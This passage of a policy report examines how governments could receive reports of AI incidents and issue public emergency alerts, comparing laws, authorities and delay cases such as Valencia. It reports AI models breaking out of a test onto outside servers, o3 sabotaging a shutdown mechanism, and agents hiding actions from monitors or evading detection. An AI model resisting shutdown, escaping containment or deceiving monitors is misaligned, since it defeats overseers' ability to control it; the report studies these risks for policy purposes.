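Probably none of these rules would have required that report. SB 53 was in force, but opening files does not injure anyone and is not obviously a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act and Article 73 did not yet apply. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach is the closest match in subject, but the report would have gone to EU authorities in Brussels.

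The case would not have justified a phone alert either, as there was no known threat to life and nothing for the public to do. It is useful because it separates the delay before discovery from the delay after it. Every deadline in the table runs from discovery, so none of them could have shortened the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI knew, which were at least half of the total. Such a deadline may also give companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents, since it never applies to one that nobody finds.

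Detecting incidents sooner requires different rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, and fines them up to a million dollars for breaking it, but lets them choose the method. China's guidelines call on providers to monitor continuously and recommend automatic, real-time checks on a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines were written for generative AI services in general, and it is uncertain whether these checks would catch an agent misusing a government website. Governments can also record unusual access to their own websites, so they don't have to wait for a company abroad to read its logs.

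### When should a report become an emergency?

Even when a report reaches the right desk promptly, the duty officer still has to know whether it describes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The study also found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that detection relied mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. The American state laws have since set out when a company must tell the government about some incidents, but not what the government should do next.

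*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing each advanced system, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would then count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a programmer without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws, an instance of the model doing so would count, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

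Ortega bases the scheme on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology, where operators report near misses as well as accidents. The comparison supports early reporting but is weaker on detection, because AI developers often lack the kind of instruments that reactor operators have for the faults they fear most. The scheme covers only publicly released systems, although Ortega accepts that similar cases could be written for internal use. As it stands, it would have missed the July attack, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Almost any surprising result could weaken some claim, so the agency would need staff to pick out the few reports that mattered within the hour.

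*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, at which nobody has observed any of these signs, to 5, at which control has fundamentally failed and harm is occurring at scale. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

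An indicator on its own is a poor reason to alert anyone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That is worrying, but it happened in a laboratory and endangered no one. All seven indicators had already appeared by February 2026, so an authority that treated each sighting as an emergency would be on permanent alert.

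The levels are more helpful for deciding how ready the alerting authority should be. At level 3, it might brief its duty officers and check its contact numbers. At level 4, it might have specialists on call and draft messages open. Level 5 is too late to begin preparing. This approach works if control is lost gradually, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think most likely, but works badly if an incident spreads from a test to a power station in an afternoon. Incidents can also be hard to assign to a level. The July attack started in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but ended inside a real company.

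Officials can use the four questions for the alert itself, and none of these is about whether a model was scheming. The indicators are useful earlier, for deciding which reports a specialist should read immediately and which can wait until the next working day.

### What a working link needs

The reporting link should begin with a single contact point, staffed day and night. Britain's central alert desk is already staffed around the clock, and other countries could give the job to a similar desk. Each large developer would have the number and would register its own round-the-clock contact, someone authorised to discuss an incident without first clearing it with the legal department. If the law leaves a company to work out during an emergency which agency is "appropriate", the company will lose time on a question officials could have settled in advance.

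The first report should be short enough to give over the telephone. California and New York both ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That is adequate for a regulator's file, but a duty officer needs to know what is in danger and where, how soon people could be hurt, which facts the company has observed and which it only suspects, whether anything could stop the harm, and whom to call back. These correspond roughly to what the officer must enter in a CAP message. The company can explain the cause later. Article 73 permits an incomplete first report followed by a full one, and both American states accept amended reports.

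Reports made in the first hour will often be wrong, and companies may object to early reporting for that reason. An authority that punished honest mistakes would soon receive only late, carefully drafted reports. The EU code deals with part of this problem by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Errors would matter more if every early report led to a public alert, but most should lead only to a few telephone calls.

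The authority also uses those calls to verify the report. The officer should ring the company back on the registered number, to rule out a simple hoax, and then ask someone who can see the effect directly. If a developer believes that its agent has entered a treatment plant's controls, the plant's engineers can check the chemical dosing much faster than investigators could reconstruct what the agent did. Where nobody outside the company can see the danger, the officer should have an AI specialist to call, perhaps at an AI safety institute. The authority has to arrange this beforehand too, or the first specialist it reaches may work for the company.

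### Routes for employees

A company may know of a danger and say nothing, through fear, confusion or an honest disagreement about how bad it is. Somani and colleagues recommended disclosure channels and legal safeguards for developers' employees, and two months later SB 53 created some of these. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a danger or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points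 out that the reporting duties are legally binding. An employee could therefore use these protections to disclose that the company had failed to report an incident.

These protections have gaps for anyone trying to raise an alarm quickly. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who notices strange traffic in a data centre might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of protected recipients does not name Cal OES, the office most likely to act on a warning. An employee could use the form that Cal OES must provide for the public, but the office "may" review public reports, whereas it must review those from developers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal route with monthly progress updates, which is reasonable for a dispute about safety practices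 but too slow to be useful in an emergency. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

A simple improvement would be to let any employee or contractor call the same duty desk the company uses, with the same legal protection they would have when reporting to the attorney general. The desk would verify these calls as it verifies the company's. Some callers would be mistaken and a few malicious, but the officer could ask the water plant whether its readings look normal without revealing who called or accusing the developer of anything.

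### Notice between governments

National reporting laws work poorly when an incident crosses borders, as in the Medicare case, which involved an American company and an Australian public service. If SB 53 had applied, the report would have gone to Cal OES, and the law does not include foreign governments among those to whom Cal OES may forward reports. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. In the EU, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, but that does not get the information to countries outside the EU.

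The more direct solution is for the developer to tell the affected government, as OpenAI eventually did, and for governments to pass on what they learn from each other's companies. Each government would need to publish a contact for AI incidents and treat a foreign warning like any other report, verifying it quickly without waiting for diplomats to agree on its wording. Smaller countries would gain the most, since few are home to a large developer and their reporting laws may be hard to enforce abroad.

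Most of the leading AI developers are in China or the United States. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Its most obvious use is to stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack by the other, a confusion that troubled the players in RAND's exercise. It could also carry a warning that an agent was heading for the other country's hospitals or power grid. To help the public, whoever received that warning in Washington or Beijing would have to pass it within minutes, at any hour, to an office that can send an alert.

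## Choosing who may activate an alert

Even if a developer's report reaches the right office within minutes, it does no good if nobody there is authorised to act on it. Activation means both deciding to send an alert and sending it. Governments wrote their rules on who may do this with wars, storms and missing children in mind. To cover AI incidents, they have to decide which existing senders should issue these alerts and how much discretion those senders should have.

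### Who can send an alert today

In the United States, the President may alert the whole country "at and for such times as he may determine". The Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025) traces this power to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. In 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, added the head of FEMA and anyone the President designates to those who may issue national alerts. People who have turned off other alerts on their phones still receive these. Nobody has ever sent one outside a test, and it is unclear what would justify one, so an AI incident would currently qualify if the President thought it did. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask the President for guidelines without amending the law.

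For smaller areas, FEMA decides which federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies may use IPAWS. Every state has at least one alerting authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Weather Service and the US Geological Survey can also send alerts about the weather and earthquakes they monitor. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private charity, can send alerts too. An alerting authority can therefore be a scientific agency or an organisation outside government.

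Congress tightened the conditions for state, tribal and local senders in 2019. The US Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020) directs FEMA to set minimum requirements for these senders. These must include guidance on which emergencies warrant an alert, procedures for confirming that an emergency is real, rules on whether one person may start an alert alone, and yearly training.

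The UK government says that only the emergency services, and departments, agencies and public bodies that deal with emergencies, will send alerts. The body named in an alert may not be the one that transmits it, because in 2023 the Cabinet Office was still sending them all, and the largest needed a minister's approval. The government's public guidance cites no statute for these arrangements. If the service rests on administrative arrangements, ministers could probably extend it to AI incidents with a written delegation, and withdraw the delegation just as easily.

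The European Union lets each member state choose who sends alerts. Article 110 of its electronic communications code covers how warnings reach people through mobile networks, and national authorities decide when to issue them. An incident that endangered people across the EU could therefore require up to 27 decisions, even if the developer had promptly told the AI Office in Brussels.

### Would AI need its own event code?

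In July 2026, the eCFR's *EAS protocol* contained no dedicated code for AI incidents or cyberattacks. The civil danger warning and the civil emergency message would cover many AI incidents, but more specific codes would often be better. If an AI agent disabled emergency calls, the obvious choice would be the code for a 911 telephone outage. If it caused a chemical leak, officials could use the hazardous materials warning or an order to shelter in place.

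Adding a new code would take some time. Under the regulation, the FCC would have to authorise the change. The new code would have to be compatible with weather radio codes. Broadcasters would then need to update their equipment and decide whether to carry the alert, since state and local codes are optional. Finally, each alerting authority would need FEMA's permission to use the code.

The FCC has added new alert codes before, most recently for missing and endangered people. But old equipment might delay the use of a new code for years. In a national test in 2023, 23 per cent of broadcasters and other participants were using outdated software or equipment that no longer supported updates. Some of those stations might not recognise an AI alert, though they would recognise a civil danger warning.

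The existing codes seem good enough for now. A separate code for AI would make alerts about AI easy to count and require states to decide in advance whether they wanted to use it, but it might also encourage officials to send an alert because AI was involved rather than because people need to do something. Officials can record AI's part in an incident afterwards, when they are more likely to know what it was.

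### Five ways to divide the decision

Once the code is settled, someone has to decide to use it. The table compares five possible designs for assigning that decision. The entries are judgments, because there is no record of any country using one of these designs for an AI incident.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister, each time | Slow, especially at night | Weak on detail, better on wider consequences | High if the government has backed the company or faces an election | High |
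| A duty officer with a standing delegation | Fast | Good on emergencies, weak on AI | Low | Low if the delegation is narrow |
| Two agencies that must agree | As slow as the slower agency | Better than either alone | Low | Very low, but either can block a justified alert |
| A technical body certifies the danger and the emergency agency sends | Slow unless both have staff on duty | Strong on AI, weak on water or power | Moderate if the body depends on developers for access | Low |
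| A developer requests an alert and an agency decides | Can start early, then depends on the agency | Strong on the developer's own model | High | Low, because the developer cannot send |

The best argument for leaving the decision to a minister is accountability. Voters can remove a minister, unlike a duty officer, for alarming the country without reason. A minister can also weigh consequences outside an emergency manager's job, such as whether an alert would look like an accusation against another country. These advantages matter most when there are several hours to decide.

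The disadvantage is that ministers have political reasons both to send alerts and to withhold them. A government that had spent years courting an AI company might hesitate to announce that the company's system had poisoned a reservoir. Abuse is harder to detect when ministers withhold an alert, because nobody outside the discussion may know that anyone proposed one.

A politician's involvement can also affect whether people believe an alert. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 study in which partisans were more likely to accept an alert as legitimate if it came from a leader of their own party. In another study, participants trusted the title "national alert" more than "presidential alert". The practical effect may be small, since researchers found little partisan division after the first national phone test in 2018, despite press predictions of a backlash. But nobody was asked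 to leave home during that test. Even where a minister approves an alert, it would be sensible to send it in the name of an emergency agency.

A duty officer can send an alert faster than a minister or agency head can. Under a standing delegation, the minister or agency head signs a document in advance that lets whoever is on shift send certain alerts without asking. Weather forecasters already work this way. The document would state the dangers it covers, the largest area the officer may alert, the wording available and whom to inform afterwards. It should also name a deputy, because an emergency can outlast a shift.

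The officer might still fail to send an alert. Before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not send warnings through the Emergency Alert System, although they could have. The Congressional Research Service notes that some officials avoid the system for fear of causing panic. An officer facing an unfamiliar AI incident would have more reason to hesitate, particularly if a false alert could end their career but they were unlikely to be blamed for a missed one. The delegation should therefore protect officers who send an alert that was reasonable given the evidence they had, and require a written explanation when they refuse a request.

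Requiring two agencies to agree reduces mistaken alerts but blocks more justified ones. Suppose that each agency, working alone, would wrongly approve one in 100 mistaken requests and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of justified ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful approvals to one in 10,000 but raises wrongful refusals to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). That trade-off would make sense for an alert telling a city to evacuate, because a mistaken evacuation can do serious harm, but not for a notice to boil water, which does little harm if it is mistaken.

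If two agencies must approve an alert, their errors probably won't be independent. Both might be relying on the same telephone call from the same developer, and then the second would often repeat the first one's mistake and add only delay. Requiring approval from a second person in the same office takes much less time. Hawaii adopted this rule for missile alerts after its false alarm in 2018, and two people must now log in separately to approve one. The second person may notice that a colleague has pressed the wrong button or selected the wrong county, but will seldom overturn the colleague's judgment about the danger.

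Few emergency managers know much about AI, so having a technical body certify the danger seems attractive. Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate. Ministers claim in the UK government's *Open letter to business leaders* that the institute has the most advanced capability of any government for understanding frontier AI. They are not neutral judges, but even if they are right, the institute could tell an officer whether a model was capable of taking over a treatment plant, but not whether the water in Leeds was safe to drink. The plant's engineers could say whether the water was safe without knowing anything about the model.

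Certification would therefore add a step in the cases where officials need it least. It would help more when only the developer can see the danger, as with an agent that has hidden in a power company's network and not yet acted. Even then, it would be better for the institute to advise the officer than to hold a veto, because with a veto, an unanswered phone call could stop an alert. The institute may also have a conflict of interest. If it relies on companies to let it test their models, it has some reason to avoid declaring those models a public danger, though it might lose more credibility by staying silent.

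A developer should certainly be able to request an alert, but it seems right not to let it send one itself. Ortega's proposed incident regime divides the work this way. The law could let private bodies send alerts, as the charity that sends child abduction alerts shows. But that charity has nothing to gain from a false alert, whereas a developer might want to blame a competitor's model or show a future court that it had warned everyone. A developer might also delay a request that would damage its share price, so officials need to be able to act without one.

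These designs are easy to combine. For a local danger that somebody has observed, the best arrangement is probably to give a duty officer narrow authority to activate alerts and have a colleague check the message. Developers could request an alert, specialists could advise by telephone, and the minister would be told at once but would not need to give approval.

A planned shutdown of electricity or another essential service is different, because a minister would probably have to approve the shutdown anyway and could approve the alert at the same time without adding delay. It would also be strange to let a duty officer announce a power cut that the government had not yet decided on.

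### What missile alerts and California suggest

After Hawaii's false alarm, Congress decided that the authority to warn of a missile aimed at a state would rest "primarily" with the federal government from April 2020. The Secretary of Homeland Security could delegate it to a state, tribal or local body, but only after reporting to Congress by mid-June 2020 that a federal alert was not feasible or not in the interests of national security.

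Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii explained the change in a statement that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quoted: "the people who know first should be the people who tell everyone else". This rule works for missiles because the body with the best information is also a public authority. The federal government has the satellites and radars that detect a launch, and a state emergency office can only repeat what the military tells it. The rule is awkward for AI because the people who know first may work for the developer. No government has an equivalent of radar for AI agents, and when an agent damages a water supply, the first people to know may be in a county laboratory.

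The missile rule fits better where the evidence is secret. If an intelligence agency learnt that terrorists were about to release a pathogen they had designed with AI, a county could not check the information and might not be allowed to see it, so a federal alert would make sense. The law also requires FEMA to set up a process for notifying a state promptly after a federal missile alert, and to work with governors on plans for what residents should do. A national warning about an AI incident would need the same local help, since federal officials are unlikely to know local details such as which schools have clean water.

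California has taken almost the opposite approach. Cal OES receives developers' reports and can probably send alerts too, so a report need not pass between agencies. Even within one agency, though, the person who reads a report may not call the warning desk.

The larger difficulty is that many leading developers are in California, but the people their systems endanger may be anywhere. The IPAWS gateway checks whether a sender has permission to alert the area specified in the message, so if Cal OES learnt that an AI agent had entered a treatment plant's systems in Nevada, it would have to persuade an authorised sender in Nevada to issue the alert.

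The authority in the affected area should send the alert when it can confirm the harm, and FEMA should send it when the danger covers several states or the evidence is secret. The office that receives the developer's report would need the other offices' duty phone numbers. If two offices could both send an alert, they should agree beforehand which goes first, because residents who receive two differently worded warnings may trust neither.

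### Safeguards against political misuse

A government might want to misuse AI alerts, for instance before an election. The most useful protections against this limit what one person can do alone and make it easy for others to find out what happened.

A closed list of triggers is one such limit, but it should list effects on the public, not causes. It might include contaminated drinking water, the release of a dangerous substance, the loss of emergency calls, a power cut in dangerous weather, forged orders that send people into danger, and the planned shutdown of an essential service. A duty officer could send an alert for anything on the list. For anything else, a senior official would have to decide and give written reasons. This would restrict the delegation while still letting the country respond to events nobody had foreseen. The British government objects to planning by scenario because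 it leaves a country unable to respond to such events.

Limits on content matter just as much. An AI alert should not name a suspected culprit, a political party or a candidate, and it should not say whether a video is genuine unless people are in danger because they believe it. In the United States, alerts sent through IPAWS are already limited to 360 characters of text or two minutes of audio, which leaves little room for a speech. But a national message sent through FEMA's direct connection to 77 radio stations can be any length, so a content rule is most needed there.

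Alerts should also expire automatically. The American broadcast format gives each message a period of validity, set in 15-minute steps up to an hour and 30-minute steps after that. An expiry time does little if the sender can renew the alert indefinitely. For each renewal, someone who did not approve the original alert should review the evidence afresh, and the decision should move to a more senior level. The delegated power to issue alerts should also lapse every year or two unless the government renews it, so that it does not stay in force after the people who understood its limits have left.

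A published log would let outsiders judge whether officials had followed the rules. FEMA already has a partial log, a feed of every public alert sent through IPAWS, but the feed is meant to pass alerts on to websites and devices, and each alert stays active for only 30 minutes or until it expires. A full log would record who asked for an alert, who approved it, what they knew at the time and which trigger they relied on. FEMA issues its digital credentials to a whole agency or jurisdiction, so the credential alone does not show which person sent a message. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could have credentials issued to individual authorities so that people can trace an alert to its originator.

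The log should include refusals too. The British decision not to send a phone alert about Northern Ireland's power supply became public only through Sky News, some months afterwards. That decision may have been right, but a refusal is hard to check for favouritism or timidity if the only record is a leak. Some entries would reveal an intelligence source or weaknesses in a power grid, so the government would need to delay publishing those details. It could still disclose straight away that somebody had asked for an alert and been refused.

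Independent review is the hardest of these safeguards to get right. When a state, tribal or local official sends a false alert, FEMA has 15 days to report to Congress on the cause, the people affected and any efforts to limit the damage. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't cover false alerts from the President or FEMA itself, or accurate alerts sent for political advantage. For AI alerts, the reviewer should be outside the chain of command, perhaps a national auditor or a cross-party committee, and should examine every alert and a sample of the refusals.

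None of this would stop a President determined to send a misleading national alert, because section 706 sets no standard that such an alert would violate. Guidelines of the kind the Congressional Research Service describes would help a little, although a President could presumably rewrite them. A statute limiting the content of national alerts would be stronger, but legislators may be reluctant to pass one because a limit that prevents abuse might also block a necessary warning in a war.

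### Emergency powers over AI companies

Proposals to give governments emergency powers over AI have focused on controlling the systems. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's report, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might reach for levers in old legislation and find them "not really attached to anything".

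The report makes 34 proposals, many of them for the government's long-delayed AI bill. According to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre proposes emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the government would regularly test the whole of society's readiness to respond. Neither TIME nor Gevao mentions a power to warn the public.

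Britain may not need a new power to issue alerts about AI incidents, since it can already send phone alerts about any life-threatening emergency. The proposed powers would still improve the warnings, because an officer who could require a company to disclose what its AI agent had accessed would have to guess less. A minister who could suspend a model might also remove the danger before an alert was needed.

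Some members of Parliament want to go further and give ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations to grant these powers. The text, in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, covers shutting down data centres as well as the AI systems they run. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the powers as a response to a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. A data centre may also host the records of a hospital or a pharmacy chain, so shutting it down could itself create a reason to warn people.

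The American equivalent is H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely.

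The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Those figures are far lower than California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

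The bill excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment. It is debatable whether this would exclude the July attack, because the models were taking a test when they broke out, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of any controlled environment. Since that attack prompted much of the interest in the bill, its sponsors should clarify whether the exclusion covers it.

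H.R. 9917 does not require anyone to warn the public. The company must notify each operator and user of the system, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, which could mean many millions of people for a popular chatbot. But the notice is about the loss of a service, and the company whose system has failed would write it. If a hospital used the model to schedule ambulances, the company would have to notify the hospital but not the people waiting for ambulances. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

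The omission is odd, because the bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk that its measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would be easy to correct without creating a new alerting authority, because FEMA belongs to the Secretary's department and its head can already send a national alert. The bill could require the Secretary, when ordering a shutdown, to decide whether anyone other than the system's users needs to take protective action and, if so, to have FEMA or the affected states warn them before the shutdown begins. If a warning might help a hostile system copy itself, the Secretary could shorten the notice or withhold it, and explain the decision to Congress afterwards.

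## Setting a time limit for the decision

A duty officer with the authority to send an alert can still take too long to send it. The main argument for pre-authorisation is that deciding in advance saves time in an emergency, and real cases of delay can be used to test that. Pre-authorisation removes the wait for permission and, if officials have also agreed the wording, some of the arguing over it. It does not help an officer who has not heard about the danger, has never used the system or is afraid of causing alarm.

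### Three hours in Valencia

Floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed about 230 people on 29 October 2024. The regional government was in charge of the emergency and could use ES-Alert, Spain's phone alert system, but phones did not sound until 20:11. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry. Most of the times below come from his testimony, published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament. The time of the first calls comes from Ara, a Catalan newspaper, and the time of the final order from El Periódico's *El funcionario clave en el Cecopi achaca el retraso del Es Alert* (2026).

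| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:10 | People are already phoning the emergency number for help; the coordination meeting opens at about this time |
| About 17:15 | Suárez points out that officials can message every phone, and suggests doing so in Utiel and Requena, where people are stranded on roofs |
| About 17:40 | He suggests an alert for the area below the Forata dam, which might fail, telling people to get to high ground |
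| About 18:00 | The meeting stops for some 45 minutes |
| 18:38 | The control room receives a milder text by email, telling people to stay at home |
| 19:50 | The order to send arrives |
| 20:11 | Phones sound, with advice to avoid travelling |

The alert went out 176 minutes after the first suggestion. Officials took 83 minutes to produce a text and get it to the control room, another 72 to authorise an alert, and 21 to adapt the message and send it.

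The middle part looks like a clear case of missing authority. Staff had instructions not to send anything without permission from the director of the flood plan, and Suárez said that no technician in Spain would send a mass alert without it. The plan delegated the director's role to the head of the emergencies agency, but only in less serious situations. Once officials declared the second level of emergency, when speed mattered more, control returned to the regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas.

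Permission was slow partly because officials tried to settle other questions first. Some wanted to tell the mayors before the public, and Suárez arranged a video call, but no mayor managed to join. Some were unsure whether the law allowed the region to restrict people's movements. According to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026), they also discussed whether to write "tipus" or "tipo" and whether "València" should have an accent, though those involved say this took only minutes. A standing delegation with approved wording would have made most of these discussions unnecessary.

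A faster decision would not have guaranteed a good alert, however. Suárez's first draft told people to go to high ground immediately. He testified that the provincial fire chief, José Miguel Basset, feared this would cause a stampede, and the advice disappeared from the next draft. Basset acknowledges his concerns about the text but denies holding up the alert (Ara, *The fire chief during the DANA storm admits he raised doubts*). The version ready at 18:38 told people to stay at home. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has since called confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). An officer free to send that text at once might have saved more than an hour but given some residents dangerous advice.

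People still dispute how far missing information contributed. Suárez said the Forata dam "hijacked" everyone's attention. He also said the meeting never received an email sent at 18:43 about rising water in the Poyo ravine, which flooded many of the worst-hit towns. The emergency number took 19,000 calls that day, and staff had no time to sort them for the people making decisions. Pilar Bernabé, the central government's delegate in the region, told the inquiry that she learnt of those calls almost a month later. She also said that she spent an hour asking for an alert to the whole province (García Nieves, 2026, *La delegada del Gobierno en la Comunidad Valenciana*).

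The official inquiries have not agreed. In the regional parliament, the governing People's Party and its ally Vox approved a report that mainly blamed inadequate information about the weather and rivers, and flood works that the central government had not built, according to Infobae's *El PP y Vox certifican en solitario el cierre de la comisión* (2026). The opposition attached a dissenting opinion. The inquiries in the two national chambers ended without conclusions when an early election closed the parliament, according to Infobae's *El final de la legislatura deja sin efecto las comisiones parlamentarias* (2026). In a ruling quoted by Crónica Económica, Judge Ruiz took almost the opposite view from the regional report, writing that there was more than enough information and that those with the power to decide ignored it, failed to grasp it or did not act on it.

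She also concluded that officials could have sent the high-ground message at about 17:20, because the system was working and they did not need approval from Madrid. She may be right about the equipment, but Suárez was then proposing an alert for Utiel and Requena, which would not have reached the towns along the Poyo unless somebody had thought to widen the area. Her investigation continues. By the second anniversary, no court had settled who was criminally responsible, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026).

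Victims' groups in Valencia made a similar complaint in September 2026, saying that an alert had arrived at 22:08, after water had entered streets and ground floors (Cerrada, 2026, *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert*).

### Kerr County and Nova Scotia

The National Weather Service, whose forecasters need nobody's permission to issue warnings, sent the first flash flood alert to phones in Kerr County, Texas, at 1:14am on 4 July 2025. The Guadalupe River rose some hours later and killed more than 100 people in the county, many of them asleep in cabins and campsites near the water.

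The county's own warning was much slower. At 4:22am a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatchers to send a message through CodeRED, a telephone service that residents sign up for, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents reported getting a message at about 6am, and others said they got nothing until after 10. State legislators heard at a hearing in the county that month that the emergency coordinator had been ill in bed and the county's senior elected official had been out of town and asleep. Authorising the dispatchers to send alerts themselves might have saved an hour or more, but it would not have woken people who had slept through the first alert or had no signal.

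The Nova Scotia case is worse, because the police never sent an alert. A gunman killed 13 people in the village of Portapique on the night of 18 April 2020. The first emergency call came at about 10pm. The gunman escaped in a replica police car and killed nine more people the next day, while the Royal Canadian Mounted Police posted warnings on Twitter. At about 10:15am, the provincial emergency office offered to send an alert to phones and televisions. Police were still drafting the message when officers shot the gunman dead at about 11:26am.

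The police could not send the alert themselves, but the body that could was offering to help, so a lack of authority was hardly the main obstacle. The Mass Casualty Commission, the public inquiry into the shootings, reported in 2023 that commanders had not thought of using the alert system and knew little about it. It also criticised the belief among police that a public warning would cause panic.

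| Case | Missing authority | Missing information | Poor training | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | Large: 72 minutes waiting for the order | Disputed | Some: doubts about what the law allowed | Large: fear of a stampede |
| Kerr County | Some: a dispatcher needed approval | Some: senior officials were asleep | Probably some | Little evidence of it |
| Nova Scotia | Small: the provincial office offered to send | Small by morning | Large | Some: fear of panic |

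These are judgments, and the categories overlap, since an official who is unsure of the rules will often hesitate as well. But Valencia is the only case where missing authority seems to explain much of the delay. This evidence supports pre-authorisation, though less strongly than its advocates might expect. The Nova Scotia police needed something to make them consider an alert on the first night. A time limit can do that, because someone must decide, or explain why they haven't, before it expires.

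### Systems that do not wait for a decision

The fastest alerts involve no human decision. J-Alert, which the Japanese government has run since 2007, sends warnings by satellite and land line to local authorities and can switch on their outdoor loudspeakers automatically. Delivery takes between a few seconds and about 20 seconds. For earthquakes, the Japan Meteorological Agency's computers issue a public warning when at least two stations detect a quake and the forecast shaking reaches "lower 5" on the Japanese scale, strong enough to knock books off shelves.

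ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, covers California, Oregon and Washington. An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly harmless wave ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. Sensors pick up the fast wave, and computers estimate the magnitude and how hard each area will shake. If the estimated magnitude is at least 5, phones get an emergency alert wherever the system predicts at least light shaking. Where sensors are close together, the first estimate can be ready within ten seconds of the quake starting. Sending the alert over the phone network takes several more seconds, so people near the epicentre may feel the quake before the alert arrives.

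J-Alert is slower for missiles because people have to assess the launch. When North Korea fired a missile over northern Japan in August 2017, the warning went out about four minutes after the launch. That was still much faster than the warning in Valencia, and officials could act that quickly because they were watching for one kind of event and had the message ready.

Earthquake early-warning systems work because they measure something closely tied to the danger. The fast wave they detect comes from the same rupture as the damaging waves, and nobody can conceal it. Even so, ShakeAlert has issued an alert for an earthquake in Nevada that never happened.

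### What could trigger an AI alert automatically?

No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI incident. An AI agent that breaks into a power company uses the same passwords and commands as the company's engineers, so a log of its actions may look like routine maintenance. An agent trying to avoid detection can also change its behaviour once it learns what the monitors look for. And there have been too few serious incidents to work out how often a given warning sign precedes real harm.

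The effects of an attack are easier to measure. A treatment plant can measure the acidity and chlorine content of the water leaving it. A telephone company can place test calls to the emergency number and count the failures. An electricity grid's frequency drops when supply falls short of demand, and relays already disconnect some customers automatically when this happens. A government order to shut down an essential service could also be a trigger.

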